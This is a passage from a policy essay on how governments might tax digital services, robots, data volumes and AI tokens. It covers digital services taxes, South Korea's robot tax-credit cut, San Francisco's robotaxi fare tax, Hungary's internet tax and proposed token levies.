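Google's surcharge may shift less of the cost to advertisers than it appears to, because Google sells most of its ads by auction. Suppose an advertiser values a click at £1.02 and is willing to bid that much before the surcharge. Afterwards it bids £1, and Google adds 2 pence. If every advertiser does this and the number of ad slots stays the same, advertisers pay no more than before and Google bears the tax, even though the invoice shows a surcharge. In the incidence formula, this is the case where supply elasticity is zero. In practice, Google can change the number of slots or set minimum prices,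 so advertisers may bear some of the cost.

The UK government's review doesn't settle the matter. It says that some companies passed on part of the tax and that UK spending on online advertising grew from £23.5 billion in 2021 to over £35 billion in 2024, but it acknowledges that growth in these markets isn't conclusive. A stronger test would compare the price of the same product on Amazon and on a marketplace too small to owe the tax, before and after Amazon raised its fees. Even this could understate the effect if the smaller marketplace raised its own fees in response.

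Costs can also accumulate when several taxable companies take part in one sale. HMRC's *DST31200* gives the example of a holidaymaker who books a flight through an online travel agent, which uses another company's reservation system. The agent and the reservation system both count as marketplaces, and each company must calculate tax on its own commission. This is a milder form of cascading than Brazil's tax on bank debits, because the tax applies only to the commissions, not the full price of the flight.

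In 2021 Maryland passed a tax on digital advertising, with rates from 2.5% to 10% depending on a company's worldwide revenue. The law prohibited companies from passing on the cost through a separate fee, surcharge or line on the bill. In August 2025 a federal appeals court struck down this prohibition as a violation of free speech but left the tax in place.

The rule wouldn't have protected customers much, because a company could still have raised its ordinary prices without mentioning the tax. But the rule could have hidden the reason for the increase, which may have been part of its appeal to lawmakers. A legislature that taxes AI companies should expect them to list the tax on customers' bills.

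### Pressure to repeal

Canada passed a 3% digital services tax in 2024, with the first payments due on June 30, 2025. Three days before the deadline, President Trump broke off trade talks over the tax. Canada announced on June 29 that it would repeal the tax. India also ended its 2% charge on foreign online sellers in August 2024 and its 6% advertising levy in April 2025, while it was negotiating over trade with the United States.

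These repeals are weak evidence of whether the taxes could be collected. Canada dropped its tax before the first deadline, and India had collected its advertising levy for almost nine years before repealing it. Foreign pressure can end a tax that works well, and may be strongest when the tax raises substantial revenue.

The United States objects that these taxes unfairly single out American companies. It formally found the UK tax discriminatory in January 2021, according to the technology industry lobby group CCIA (2026). Later that year it agreed not to impose tariffs while countries negotiated a replacement that would let them tax part of the profits of the largest multinationals. TaxWatch reports that the US government announced in early 2025 that it would leave that agreement. The UK and France had both planned to end their taxes once the replacement took effect, so the taxes have stayed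 in place.

The threats grew in June 2026, when Trump promised an immediate 100% tariff on the exports of countries that tax US digital companies (CBS News, *Trump vows immediate 100% tariff if countries levy digital services tax*). British business groups warned that a dispute could cost manufacturers billions (Koopman, 2026, *UK firms ‘bracing for change’ as Trump revives tariff threat*). That would be more than the tax raises, and it would fall on companies that don't owe the tax.

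By August the UK was signaling that it might reconsider its digital services tax (Ventura, 2026, *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat*). The tax appears to have survived the October Budget. The law firm Travers Smith's *Budget Tracker (2026)* (2026), which lists rumored measures that the Budget adopted, includes no change to it. But the government had reportedly dropped a proposed "warehouse tax" for fear of a trade war with the United States, even though warehouses are easy to find and tax (Armstrong, 2026, *Warehouse tax ‘dropped over fears of Trump trade war’*).

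*White House opposes proposed European tax on Big Tech* (Kitson, 2026) describes a proposal from the president of the European Council to tax companies with over €750 million in worldwide revenue and at least €50 million in Europe. The US State Department rejects the proposal. Every EU member state would have to agree to it, and Ireland, Sweden, Malta and the Netherlands are reluctant.

A foreign government that taxed AI would probably face the same threats, since the largest AI providers are mostly American. British campaigners have already asked their government to extend the digital services tax to AI companies, in a letter published as Tax Justice UK's *Don’t cave in to Trump on digital services tax* (2026). A US tax on the same companies wouldn't provoke US tariffs, but Congress would have to pass it.

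### An agent on a rented server

Suppose a florist in Leeds uses an agent to buy vases on a large online marketplace. A company in Singapore operates the agent on a rented server in Ireland. The seller is in Vietnam, so the UK can tax the marketplace's commission only if the buyer counts as a UK user.

If the agent logs in to the florist's own account, the UK rules work well. The marketplace has a billing and delivery address in Leeds, and these outweigh the Irish IP address, as they did for the wine buyer in Runcorn. The result under the French rules would be less certain for a florist in Lyon, because the device that connects to the marketplace is arguably the server. France lets companies consider where the business behind a purchase is established, but that alone can't settle the question.

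The UK rules become much weaker if the Singapore company buys for thousands of customers through its own account. HMRC's *DST31000* explains that when a company uses a service, the user is normally whoever signed the contract, and that in sales between businesses the marketplace doesn't have to trace the purchase to the final consumer. The marketplace would therefore normally treat the Singapore company, not the florist, as the user. A delivery to Leeds might still reveal where the customer is, but a purchase of data has no delivery address.

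HMRC's *DST31400* notes that HMRC can challenge arrangements that route purchases through a foreign user when a main purpose is to save this tax, but the florist probably chose the agent because it was cheap or good at finding vases, rather than to save tax. The result might also change if the Singapore company counted as a marketplace rather than a buyer, since HMRC expects one marketplace to look through another to the real customer. Whether the agent's operator is a buyer, a reseller or a marketplace could depend on a few lines in its terms of service.

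With payments over x402, the seller may see only a wallet and an IP address. HMRC's manual says that a company with only an IP address can reasonably assume that the user is normally in that address's location. This makes sense in HMRC's example of someone booking a massage, but the florist's agent has an IP address in Ireland, so the florist would be treated as a user there despite being based in Leeds.

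Companies can tolerate some mistakes about users' locations because they only need a reasonably accurate total for each country. The mistakes caused by British tourists in Spain and Spanish tourists in Britain, for example, roughly cancel out. Mistakes about agents wouldn't cancel out this way, because many agents run in a small number of large data centers. If agents on servers in Virginia made a tenth of UK customers' purchases, and sellers used IP addresses to locate buyers, the UK's tax base would lose about a tenth of the revenue from those customers. A country with many data centers and few customers would gain taxable revenue that had little to do with its own users.

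Sellers could ask each agent to state its customer's country. The operator usually knows the country from its billing records, and software could send it with every purchase at almost no cost. Someone would still have to check it. A government can audit a large operator's customer list, as value-added tax authorities already do with other sellers' records, but a developer who runs an agent at home could enter any country with a lower tax.

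## Robot taxes

A factory robot stands in one place, so a tax authority can find it more easily than an AI agent on a rented server. The idea of taxing robots drew wide attention in 2017, when newspapers linked it to the European Parliament, Bill Gates and the South Korean government within about six months, but no robot tax resulted.

### Europe, Gates and South Korea

The European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), drafted by a committee under Mady Delvaux, dealt mainly with who is liable when a robot causes harm. In one clause of its introduction, it said lawmakers should examine a tax on robots' work, or a fee for using and maintaining a robot, to support and retrain people who lost their jobs, but it gave no rate.

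Insurance Journal (2017) reported that the full Parliament adopted a resolution on robotics on February 16 but rejected the idea of a robot tax, to the relief of the robotics industry. Agence Europe's *European Parliament rejects idea of basic universal income* puts the vote at 396 to 123 with 85 abstentions, while the European Parliament's *Civil law rules on robotics* puts it at 451 to 138 with 20 abstentions. Both counts are for the whole resolution, so neither shows how many members supported the tax.

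The next day Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, said that governments should tax companies' use of robots to slow automation and pay for other kinds of work. *Should Robots Pay Taxes?* (Abbott and Bogenschneider, 2018) quotes an interview in which he said that "exactly how you'd do it, measure it" was an interesting thing to start discussing. Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, called the argument "profoundly misguided". He saw robots as creators of wealth and objected to singling them out, according to Naked Capitalism's *Taxing Robots?* (2017).

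*Korea takes first step to introduce 'robot tax'* (Yoon, 2017) reported in August 2017 that South Korea would reduce a tax break for companies that bought automation equipment. Companies still paid less tax if they bought robots than if they didn't, although other newspapers called the change the world's first robot tax. According to The Korea Times' *Don't tax the robot* (2025), the credit fell from 3% to 1% of the investment for large companies and from 5% to 3% for mid-sized ones, but stayed at 7% for small ones. A large company that spent 1 billion won on a production line therefore got back 10 million won instead of 30 million, as if the price had risen by 2%.

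A cut to a tax credit is much easier to administer than a new tax. A company that wants the credit has to claim it and show that its equipment qualifies. If the government taxed the same equipment, the company would have a reason to describe it as something else. But a government can cut a credit only until it reaches zero, and large Korean companies had only a 1% credit left.

The government soon changed course. After weak investment, it planned in 2019 to raise the tax credit to 2% for large companies and 10% for small and medium-sized ones, according to The Nation's *Korea to raise tax credit rate for corporate facility investments, R&D* (2019). In January 2021, a single investment credit replaced the separate credits for productivity equipment and other categories, according to PwC's *Korea, Republic of*.

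Still, the cut seems to have affected what companies bought. One chapter of *Essays on the real effects of Taxation* (2026), written with Holtmann, Cho, Koch and Langenmayr, found that robot installations in Korean industries fell by 28% relative to the same industries in Japan. That is a large response to a 2% change in price, and the comparison would also include the effects of anything else that affected Korean companies but not Japanese ones. But there is similar evidence within Korea, where industries with more affected companies installed fewer robots.

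### What an auditor would have to prove

Abbott and Bogenschneider want the tax system to treat robots and workers equally. US employers pay payroll tax on wages but not on machines, and can often deduct the cost of a machine early. In one of their examples, a company spends $100,000 on either a robot that lasts seven years or wages over seven years. In the first year, it might deduct $50,000 for the robot but only about $14,300 for the wages. At the current 21% corporate tax rate, the robot deduction lowers that year's tax by $10,500, and the wage deduction lowers it by about $3,000. The total deductions are equal, but the company gets the tax savings sooner if it buys the robot.

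They suggest five remedies, which require very different evidence.

| Proposal | What officials can already see | What they would have to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Deny deductions for automation | What the company bought and when | Which purchases are automation, and how automated the company is |
| Tax layoffs caused by automation | How many people the company laid off | That a machine was the cause |
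| Cut employers' payroll taxes | Wages | Nothing new |
| Tax companies with high profits relative to their payroll | Profits and payroll | What ratio is normal in each industry |
| Raise the corporate tax rate | Profits | Nothing new |

Irwin and colleagues rate the first two proposals "low" on auditability. They give a "high" rating to payroll reform and a higher corporate tax, the only proposals with no reference to robots.

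Each of the easier options has a drawback. Payroll taxes from workers and employers made up about a third of federal tax collections when Abbott and Bogenschneider wrote, so abolishing the employers' part would lose a large amount of revenue, which is a problem if the purpose is to protect revenue from automation. A higher corporate tax would also fall on companies that hadn't automated anything.

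The tax on profits relative to payroll comes closest to targeting automation without defining it, but it can also penalize outsourcing. Suppose a company has $10 million in profit and a payroll of $5 million, a ratio of 2. If it moves half its staff to a contractor at the same cost, the ratio doubles to 4, although the same people do the same work. A highly automated company could lower its ratio by merging with a cleaning business.

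### An arm, a macro, a checkout and an agent

Denying deductions or taxing machines directly requires a definition, and existing definitions differ on ordinary cases. The European Parliament committee wanted a common EU definition of a smart robot as one that has some autonomy, adapts its behavior to its surroundings and has "at least a minor physical support", which seems to mean a body of some kind. Abbott and Bogenschneider quote a much broader definition of automation as "all the ways computers and machines help people perform tasks more quickly".

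| Machine | Smart robot under the committee's description? | Automation under the broad definition? | Did it replace a worker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial arm that repeats one motion | Probably not, because it doesn't adapt | Yes | Perhaps, but the factory might have closed without it |
| Spreadsheet macro, a short program that repeats office steps | No, because it has no body | Yes | It may save ten people half an hour a day each |
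| Self-checkout in a supermarket | Doubtful, because it adapts very little | Yes | Partly, though shoppers now do the scanning |
| AI agent that drafts replies for a clerk | No, unless its server counts as a body | Yes | The clerk still has a job and answers more letters |

The committee's description could leave out all four, including the arm, which is what most people imagine when they hear "robot". The broad definition includes all of them and the $300 office printer. If a law listed the taxable machines instead, engineers would design machines that weren't on the list.

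Even with an agreed definition, robots are hard to count. Suppose a government charges $5,000 a year per robot, and a packaging line has six arms bolted to one frame. The owner would count one robot and owe $5,000, while an inspector might count six and ask for $30,000. Manufacturers would soon put more arms on each frame. Software is even harder to count, because a company can have one agent process 1,000 invoices or start 1,000 copies that each process one and shut down.

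A tax on a robot's price avoids the need to count robots, but it gives suppliers more reason to label part of the price as something else. A supplier that sells an arm for $100,000 could instead charge $40,000 for the arm and $60,000 for programming, training and maintenance. The government would then have to decide how much of the contract was really for the robot.

The committee also suggested an EU register for certain kinds of advanced robots. Car registration can be enforced because the police can stop a car without plates, but a factory robot never leaves the building and works just as well unregistered.

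### Jobs that would have existed

A tax on displaced workers seems to avoid these problems, because it counts people. But it depends on a number that nobody can observe:

jobs displaced = jobs the company would have had without the machine − jobs it has

Suppose an insurer has 100 claims clerks, starts using AI agents, and a year later has 80. If the number of claims hasn't changed, the agents have probably displaced 20 clerks. If claims fell by 10%, the insurer might have needed only 90 clerks anyway, so the agents displaced 10. If claims rose by 10%, it might have needed 110, so they displaced 30. A levy of $10,000 per displaced job would come to $200,000, $100,000 or $300,000. The insurer knows far more about its business than the tax authority does, and has an incentive to argue that it would have cut the jobs anyway.

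Many job losses involve no layoff. An insurer whose business grows by half might use agents instead of hiring 50 more clerks. A new insurer might never employ a clerk. Companies can also wait for workers to retire. Abbott and Bogenschneider expect some companies to lay workers off before the law takes effect, so they would measure employment from an earlier date.

Researchers estimate the missing number by comparing similar groups, but the results aren't always conclusive. The Korean study compared companies that lost part of their credit with companies that didn't. Employment rose at affected companies that had easy access to money, but the average effect across all companies was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The study also cites work by Kang and colleagues, who found that employment rose by about 3.8% at companies with revenue between 50 and 200 billion won. These are averages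 over many companies, whereas a tax inspector would need an answer for one insurer and would have no identical insurer to compare it with.

National statistics don't help much. ITIF's *Hyundai Motor's Humanoid Robot Debate and Korea's Real AI Challenge* (2026), from a US think tank that opposes robot taxes, notes that layoffs caused by technology are hard to measure in Korea as they happen. It also cites an OECD analysis that found no clear evidence that AI had reduced overall employment there.

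Governments can tax layoffs if they don't try to prove what caused them. Many US states already charge employers more for unemployment insurance when they lay off more people, and Abbott and Bogenschneider's levy would use the same records. Ramzanali lists a layoff tax and a robot tax as separate options. A general layoff tax would be fairly easy to collect, but it would also apply to businesses that laid off workers because they had lost customers, when they could least afford it.

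### Is a robot tax worth having?

The article *A Taxing Dilemma* observes that most research on robot taxes is about whether to have one, and much less is about how to run one. The main economic argument against a robot tax comes from Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees, who showed in 1971 that a government with a full set of well-designed taxes on what people buy and earn should not also tax the things businesses use in production. Their result assumes that there are no untaxed pure profits, meaning profits beyond a normal return on investment.

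Suppose a warehouse can pack 1,000 boxes with a machine for $90 or with workers for $100. A 20% tax on the machine raises its cost to $108, so the warehouse hires the workers. The government collects nothing, and packing the boxes uses $10 more of society's resources. A tax on the boxes would raise money without changing how the warehouse packs them.

The argument against taxing robots weakens if the government can't redistribute income precisely. *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2022) models an economy in which robots replace routine workers and make other workers more productive. If the government could tax the two groups separately, it would transfer money to routine workers and not tax robots. But it sees only what people earn, and if it taxes high earners too heavily, they work less. A robot tax raises routine workers' wages relative to everyone else's, so the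 government needs to redistribute less through the income tax.

In their model, young people can choose which kind of work to train for, but older routine workers can't switch. The tax is worthwhile only while those older workers still have jobs, and the best rate is zero once they have retired. A permanent robot tax would therefore need another justification.

*Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (Costinot and Werning, 2023) reaches a similar conclusion in a more general model. It uses estimates of how robots affect wages at different income levels to arrive at a tax of 1% to 3.7% of a robot's value. It also shows that the best rate may fall as automation spreads, even while inequality grows. The rate depends on how much one more robot would add to inequality, and that effect can shrink when there are already many robots.

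These rates are too low to stop most automation. With a 3.7% tax, the $90 packing machine costs $93.33, which is still less than the workers cost. Only companies that barely preferred automation would change their plans.

Low rates also leave little money to pay for enforcement. A 3.7% tax on a $50,000 industrial arm raises $1,850, which might justify an inspection. The same tax on a clerk's $20-a-month AI subscription raises 74 cents a month, and the government would still have to decide whether the software was a robot. *Optimal Taxation of Intermediate Goods in a Partially Automated Society* assumes that officials can't make such distinctions. Because companies would exploit different rates, it applies one rate to all automating technology, whether it replaces workers or helps them. The best rate in that model is still above zero, so there is an economic case for the tax even if "robot"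 is poorly defined. But taxing all such technology would require far more tax returns than taxing only industrial arms.

### San Francisco taxes the ride

Driverless taxis are robots that have arguably taken over people's jobs, and San Francisco has taxed their fares since January 2020. The San Francisco Business and Tax Regulations Code (2019) sets the tax at 3.25% of the fare, or 1.5% if the passenger has asked to share the ride. These are the highest rates California law allows, according to the text published by FindLaw. Voters approved the tax in November 2019, and it expires in November 2045.

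The same rates apply to rides with human drivers booked through companies such as Uber and Lyft. The city wanted to raise money for public transit and safer streets, not to protect drivers' jobs. Until the end of 2024, rides in electric cars were taxed at 1.5%, which gave driverless cars an advantage if they were electric.

If a passenger books through a ride-hailing company, that company pays the tax, even if the car has no driver. Otherwise, the operator of the driverless car pays. Companies file monthly returns. The San Francisco Treasurer's *Traffic Congestion Mitigation Tax (TCM)* estimates revenue of $30 million to $35 million a year from all covered rides. Very few companies have to file for driverless rides. In August 2025, only one major operator offered a full commercial service in the city, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Conceptual Safety-Focused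 AV Permitting Framework* (2025).

San Francisco taxes only rides that begin in the city, and only the part of the fare attributed to travel within it. Suppose a passenger pays $40 for a 15-mile ride, of which 6 miles are in the city. The taxable part is 6/15 of the fare, or $16, and the tax is 52 cents. The company may instead treat half of the fare as taxable, which makes the tax 65 cents. It must then do the same for every ride that leaves the city in that period, so it can't choose whichever method lowers its tax on each ride.

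Bundling does little to reduce the tax either, because the city presumes that the whole fee for a monthly ride subscription is for rides unless the company can show otherwise. The Nevada Revised Statutes' *Imposition and amount of tax on autonomous vehicle network companies* sets a similar tax at 3% of the total fare, including every surcharge. The Nevada Legislature set the same rate for ride-hailing companies with human drivers.

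A ride-hailing trip is easy to tax because the passenger pays a price for it, the operator needs a permit, and the pickup happens on a particular street. The company already records all of this to run its business. The city doesn't have to decide how autonomous the car was, because the company pays the same rate whether or not the car drives itself.

A higher rate for driverless rides would probably work too. On a $20 fare, 3.25% is 65 cents, so no company would put a person in the driver's seat just to avoid the tax.

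A tax on fares still misses the time robotaxis spend waiting between rides. Waymo's cars have spent 3.5 million hours doing this in busy California downtowns, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Robotaxis are Skipping the Pump and the Meter*, which estimates that parking for that long would have cost $17 million to $27 million. A percentage tax also raises nothing when rides are free. In July 2026, Waymo couldn't yet charge California passengers for rides in its newest model, as Ars Technica's *Free Waymo rides in California?* (2026) reported.

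A bill in Washington, D.C., would charge robotaxi operators 15 cents per mile to discourage empty cars from circling, according to Axios' *Robotaxi growth meets a regulatory maze* (2026). A car that drove 5 miles empty and 5 miles with a passenger would owe $1.50, half of it for the empty miles. An operator can't easily reduce its taxable miles by repackaging its service, because the distance driven stays the same.

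Governments could tax some of what AI agents do the way San Francisco taxes rides. If a customer pays $50 for a translation, the seller could owe the same percentage whether a person or an agent did the work, so the law wouldn't have to define an agent. But like a levy on agents' payments, this tax wouldn't cover the work that a company's own agents do for it.

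## Taxes on units of data

San Francisco's tax on rides doesn't require a definition of a robot, and neither would a tax on data. Every email, picture and film consists of bits, the ones and zeros that computers store and send. Eight bits make a byte, 1,000 bytes a kilobyte, 1,000 kilobytes a megabyte and 1,000 megabytes a gigabyte. Computers count bytes automatically, and the count for a given file is the same on any computer. People have proposed taxing these units since the 1990s.

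### The bit tax

Arthur Cordell, an economist who advised the Canadian government, and Ran Ide, a Canadian broadcasting executive, proposed a "bit tax" in a 1994 paper for the Club of Rome, an international think tank. They argued that computer networks were creating wealth but few jobs, so governments could no longer rely on taxing wages and goods. Supporters of AI taxes make nearly the same argument today. Cordell and Ide wanted to tax network traffic and have phone, cable and satellite companies collect the money.

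Cordell suggested a rate of a millionth of a cent per bit. The tax on a page of text, at about 2 kilobytes, would be 0.016 cents. That seemed tiny when most people sent text over slow phone lines, but a two-hour film in high definition can take 6 gigabytes, on which the tax would be $480. In 1999 the UN Development Programme suggested an eighth of Cordell's rate, one cent for 100 emails of 10 kilobytes each. Even at that rate, the tax on the film would be $60. Legislatures would have had to cut the rate repeatedly as files grew.

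Luc Soete and Karin Kamp, economists at Maastricht University, took up the idea in 1996. They worried that the internet would erode value-added tax (VAT). A shop charged VAT on a music CD, but a customer could download the same songs from a foreign server without paying any. Soete also chaired a group of experts who advised the European Commission and recommended studying a tax on units of data.

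The Commission rejected the bit tax in April 1997 because VAT already applied to electronic sales. This was only partly true, since Europeans who bought downloads from companies outside the EU generally paid no VAT until the rules changed in 2003. Still, extending VAT was probably the better solution, because VAT depends on the price. At Cordell's rate, the tax on a $10 e-book of one megabyte would be 8 cents, less than 1% of its price, while the tax on a $4 film rental would be 120 times its price.

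### Hungary charges by the gigabyte

In October 2014, Hungary's government proposed charging internet providers 150 forints (about 60 US cents) for each gigabyte of traffic. Hungary had taxed phone calls by the minute since 2012, and the government presented the new charge as an extension of that tax. The rate was less than a hundredth of Cordell's, but Hungarian networks had carried about 1.17 billion gigabytes in 2013, so the tax would have come to about 175 billion forints, more than the providers' entire revenue from internet service. The government had planned to raise only about 20 billion.

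Tens of thousands of people marched in Budapest, and some threw old computer parts at the ruling party's headquarters. The party offered to cap the tax at 700 forints a month for a household and 5,000 for a business. A household would have reached its cap after 4.7 gigabytes, less data than one film. For most homes, the tax would have become a flat fee of about $3 a month, with no need to count gigabytes. The protests continued, and Prime Minister Viktor Orbán withdrew the plan on October 31.

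Hungary's providers could almost certainly have measured the traffic. The plan failed because users expected to pay the tax, though providers would legally have owed it. Taxes on AI companies are more popular for now. Ramzanali cites an October 2026 poll in which 64% of voters in US battleground states supported new taxes on AI and big technology companies. That support might weaken if the companies added the tax to customers' bills, as Google and Amazon did with digital services taxes.

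### What US states may charge

No US state could copy Hungary's plan, because the Internet Tax Freedom Act, which Congress passed in 1998 and made permanent in 2016, bars states and cities from taxing internet access. The act also bars "multiple" and "discriminatory" taxes on electronic commerce. A tax is multiple if two states tax the same sale and neither gives credit for the other's tax. It is discriminatory if, for example, a state taxes an online sale but doesn't apply the same rate to a similar sale made another way.

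The ban on discriminatory taxes is the main obstacle to a state levy on agents' calls. The Act defines electronic commerce broadly enough to include the delivery of services or information over the internet even when nobody pays. If a state charged one cent each time an agent asked an online service for a credit report, but nothing when a bank clerk asked for the same report by phone, the levy would probably be illegal. Tom Steyer, who ran for governor of California in 2026, might have run into this problem with his proposed charge of a "fraction of a cent" on AI use. His campaign told Bloomberg Tax that the charge would cover large-scale corporate use and not consumers, but the Act protects businesses too.

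A state could reply that no offline sale is similar enough to an agent's call to compare the two. Courts have sometimes accepted this kind of argument. In 2019 an Illinois appeals court let Chicago tax streaming video more heavily than some live performances because the court didn't consider the two similar. But in 2022 a Maryland judge struck down the state's digital advertising tax, partly because Maryland didn't tax other advertising. The state's highest court threw out that ruling the next year on procedural grounds, without deciding whether the tax was discriminatory.

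The Act probably wouldn't protect a call between two programs on one company's server from state taxes, because the call never crosses the internet. States may therefore be free to tax the calls that are hardest for them to count. States could also tax a service at the same rate whether a person or an agent provides it.

Some lawmakers want a broader ban. The American Legislative Exchange Council, a group of conservative state legislators and businesses, drafts bills for states to copy. Its *Artificial Intelligence Tax Non-Discrimination Act* would bar taxes that apply to AI but not to equivalent software. It would also forbid any tax specifically on the computing power that AI uses, which could protect calls inside a company. The draft lists "data throughput" among the measures of computing power, so a state that adopted it could hardly tax AI by the kilobyte. But a later legislature could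 repeal the ban in the same bill that created a tax, which it could not do with a federal law.

Neither the 1998 Act nor ALEC's draft would stop Congress from imposing similar taxes. The Act only expresses the view that Congress shouldn't, and the draft urges Congress to prohibit them.

### The Kelly bill

Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat from Arizona, introduced the Make AI Work for Americans Act on September 24, 2026. It would create three taxes on the largest technology companies, according to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (2026). These are a tax on digital advertising revenue, another on AI companies' "excess profits", and a third on AI use, based on the data the AI generates. The money would go into a fund for job training, small businesses and higher unemployment benefits. The fund would start with $30 billion from the Treasury and repay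 it over time. The bill had no co-sponsors when Kelly introduced it.

The third tax uses an odd unit. Leahey (2026), a Bloomberg Tax columnist, notes that the bill taxes "computational processing" but defines a unit of it as 10 kilobytes of binary data. Kilobytes measure the size of data, which can be tiny even when a computer has done a lot of work. For example, a model may work for an hour on a hard question and answer "no", which takes two bytes. Leahey also argues more broadly that the bill's link between the technology it taxes and economic harm is weak.

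Kelly's supporters have mostly defended the bill's purpose. Senator Mark Kelly's *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) quotes Gene Sperling, a former White House economic adviser, praising the bill's "admirably detailed revenue proposals". Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer, liked that the industry would pay, "so the cost doesn't fall on workers alone". Both commented on the day Kelly introduced the bill, before Leahey's criticism, so their comments don't answer it. Workers could still bear part of the tax through higher prices.

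One possible argument for taxing by the kilobyte is that a kilobyte is the same at every company, whereas AI companies divide text into tokens differently. A House bill from August would tax tokens instead.

Senator Mark Kelly had earlier suggested charging for large-scale use of power, water and land, in a 2025 plan described in *Kelly Releases AI for America, a Roadmap for Lasting Leadership*. A megawatt-hour of electricity is a closer measure of computing work than a kilobyte of data, and utilities already meter electricity.

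### A memo, a picture and a minute of video

Roll Call's account gives no rate for the tax on generated data, so the examples here use an assumed rate of a hundredth of a cent per 10-kilobyte unit. One unit holds roughly 2,500 tokens of English text. A 5,000-word legal memo takes about 30 kilobytes, or three units. A one-megabyte picture is 100 units, and a minute of high-definition video, at 60 megabytes, is 6,000.

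The same content can also take up much more or less space depending on how it is compressed. The first column of figures below is for uncompressed data, which in a picture or video has a separate color value for every pixel. The last column is for a heavily compressed file.

| What the AI produces | Tax on uncompressed data | Tax on an ordinary file | Tax on a smaller file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal memo | 0.03 cents (30 kilobytes) | 0.03 cents (30 kilobytes) | 0.01 cents (10 kilobytes) |
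| Picture | 3 cents (3 megabytes) | 1 cent (1 megabyte) | 0.2 cents (200 kilobytes) |
| Minute of video | $112 (11.2 gigabytes) | 60 cents (60 megabytes) | 15 cents (15 megabytes) |

With ordinary files, the tax on the video is 2,000 times the tax on the memo, even though a lawyer might have charged thousands of dollars for the memo and the video might be a clip made for fun. If the aim is to tax AI that replaces workers, this tax would collect very little when AI does many of the office jobs that people worry about. Repaying the $30 billion from this tax alone would require taxing 750 quadrillion tokens of text or 50 billion minutes of video.

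Compressing a file lowers the tax on it, even though the work is the same. Software can restore the text of the compressed memo perfectly, and many viewers wouldn't notice the detail lost from the smaller picture and video. An AI company could also send a chart as a few kilobytes of drawing instructions, which the customer's computer turns into a picture. The tax would also vary by language. In the most common text format, English letters take one byte, most Russian letters two, and Hindi letters three, so the tax on a memo in Russian could be nearly twice the tax on one of the same length in English.

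A law could require companies to measure data before compression, but then the tax on a minute of video would be $112. Lawmakers could avoid this by setting a standard size for each kind of file. That would amount to separate taxes on a page of text, a picture and a minute of video, which they might as well set directly.

The tax on an agent's work depends on what the law counts as generated data and how it rounds the amount. In the printer errand, the model writes 50,000 tokens over 100 steps. This is about 200 kilobytes, or 20 units, and the tax is 0.2 cents. If the law also counted what the model reads, the total would be about 2,040 units and the tax 20 cents. Each of the model's replies is about 2 kilobytes, so if the law rounded every reply up to a full unit, the tax would apply to 100 units instead of 20. Programmers would then have a reason to combine replies.

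### Who reads the meter

Without that kind of rounding, a data tax is much harder to avoid by bundling than a tax on payments. A company can combine a thousand payments into one, but merging a thousand 10-kilobyte files still leaves about 10 megabytes of data. Compression reduces the total, but text can shrink only so far before it loses words, and companies already compress most pictures and video to save on storage and network costs.

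The meters needed to tax data also exist already. Mobile phone companies bill customers by the gigabyte, and cloud companies, which rent out servers, charge for data that leaves their data centers. They can count encrypted data as easily as any other kind, because encryption hides the contents of a message but not its approximate size.

But network operators can't use these meters to determine who or what made the data. A one-megabyte picture from an AI model and a one-megabyte photo from a phone look the same to them. So internet providers couldn't collect Kelly's tax, though they could have collected Hungary's. AI companies would have to count the data themselves, and they may have no billing records in kilobytes because they usually charge for text by the token.

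An auditor could check the company's figures against its network bills, which should show at least as much data leaving the data center as the company says it sent to customers. The bills wouldn't cover data that stays inside the data center, such as a report that one agent writes for another on the same server.

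## Token taxes and the problem of counting tokens

Unlike kilobytes, tokens already appear in most AI companies' billing records. Supporters of a token tax see this as its main advantage.

### The proposals

In May 2026 Mark Cuban, a US investor, proposed that commercial AI providers pay a federal tax of less than 50 cents per million tokens, according to Digital Today. He would exempt open-source models, which anyone can download and run, and models that run on people's own devices. He hoped the tax would push AI companies to use less electricity, and he expected it to raise about $10 billion a year at first. Raising that much at 50 cents per million would take 20 quadrillion tokens a year, or about 55 trillion a day. That volume is plausible, since *Token-as-a-Utility* (Aun, Liew and colleagues, 2026) cites an official count of over 140 trillion tokens a day in China by March.

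In *Start collecting an AI "token tax" now*, Gabriel Weinberg suggests a 10% surcharge on what AI companies charge for tokens. He runs DuckDuckGo, a search company that would pay the tax itself. He chose 10% because he estimates that employers pay about that much in payroll taxes. The money would go into a protected fund, and Congress would decide later how to spend it on displaced workers.

In 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested a levy of 3% of the revenue from model use, and admitted that it wasn't in his economic interest. The AI Daily Brief's *The Case for an AI Token Tax* (2026) describes his idea alongside a proposal from Mallory McMorrow, then a Senate candidate in Michigan, to tax each token at a fraction of a cent. Even a hundredth of a cent per token would be $100 per million tokens, or 200 times Cuban's rate.

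*Taxing times*, Ben Ansell's paper for the British think tank IPPR, includes a token tax among its ideas for a future in which AI concentrates wealth and perhaps causes mass unemployment. Ansell expects the tax to require consistent auditing of AI companies, and therefore probably international cooperation.

Irwin and colleagues offer the most detailed plan. In their example, an AI company that bills $1 for tokens owes 10 cents in tax. They would tax only final consumers' use, exempt AI companies below a revenue threshold, and set separate rates for different model families.

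Cuban and McMorrow would tax tokens by number, while Weinberg, Amodei, and Irwin and colleagues would take a share of the money. The House bill from August also taxes tokens by value.

### Why a token is not a standard unit

A program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens before a model processes it. Developers build a tokenizer from a large sample of text, and letters that often occur together in the sample become a single token. A common English word is usually one token, while a rare word is usually several. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (Roberts, Han and Albanie, 2026) found that "antidisestablishmentarianism" takes 5 tokens in Google's Gemini and 9 in early versions of Meta's Llama.

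They also ran ten tokenizers on eight kinds of text. For most kinds, including essays, computer code and web pages, the highest and lowest counts differed by about 20% to 50%. For numbers and emojis, the highest count was twice the lowest.

The differences are much larger in languages that are rare in the samples or use other alphabets. The next table shows how many tokens a text needs in these languages compared with the same text in English.

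| Language | With one tokenizer | With another |
|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 1.56 times (GPT-4o) | 4.5 times (Qwen2.5 and Mistral) |
| Marathi | 3.0 times (DeepSeek-V3) | 5.0 times (GPT-4) |
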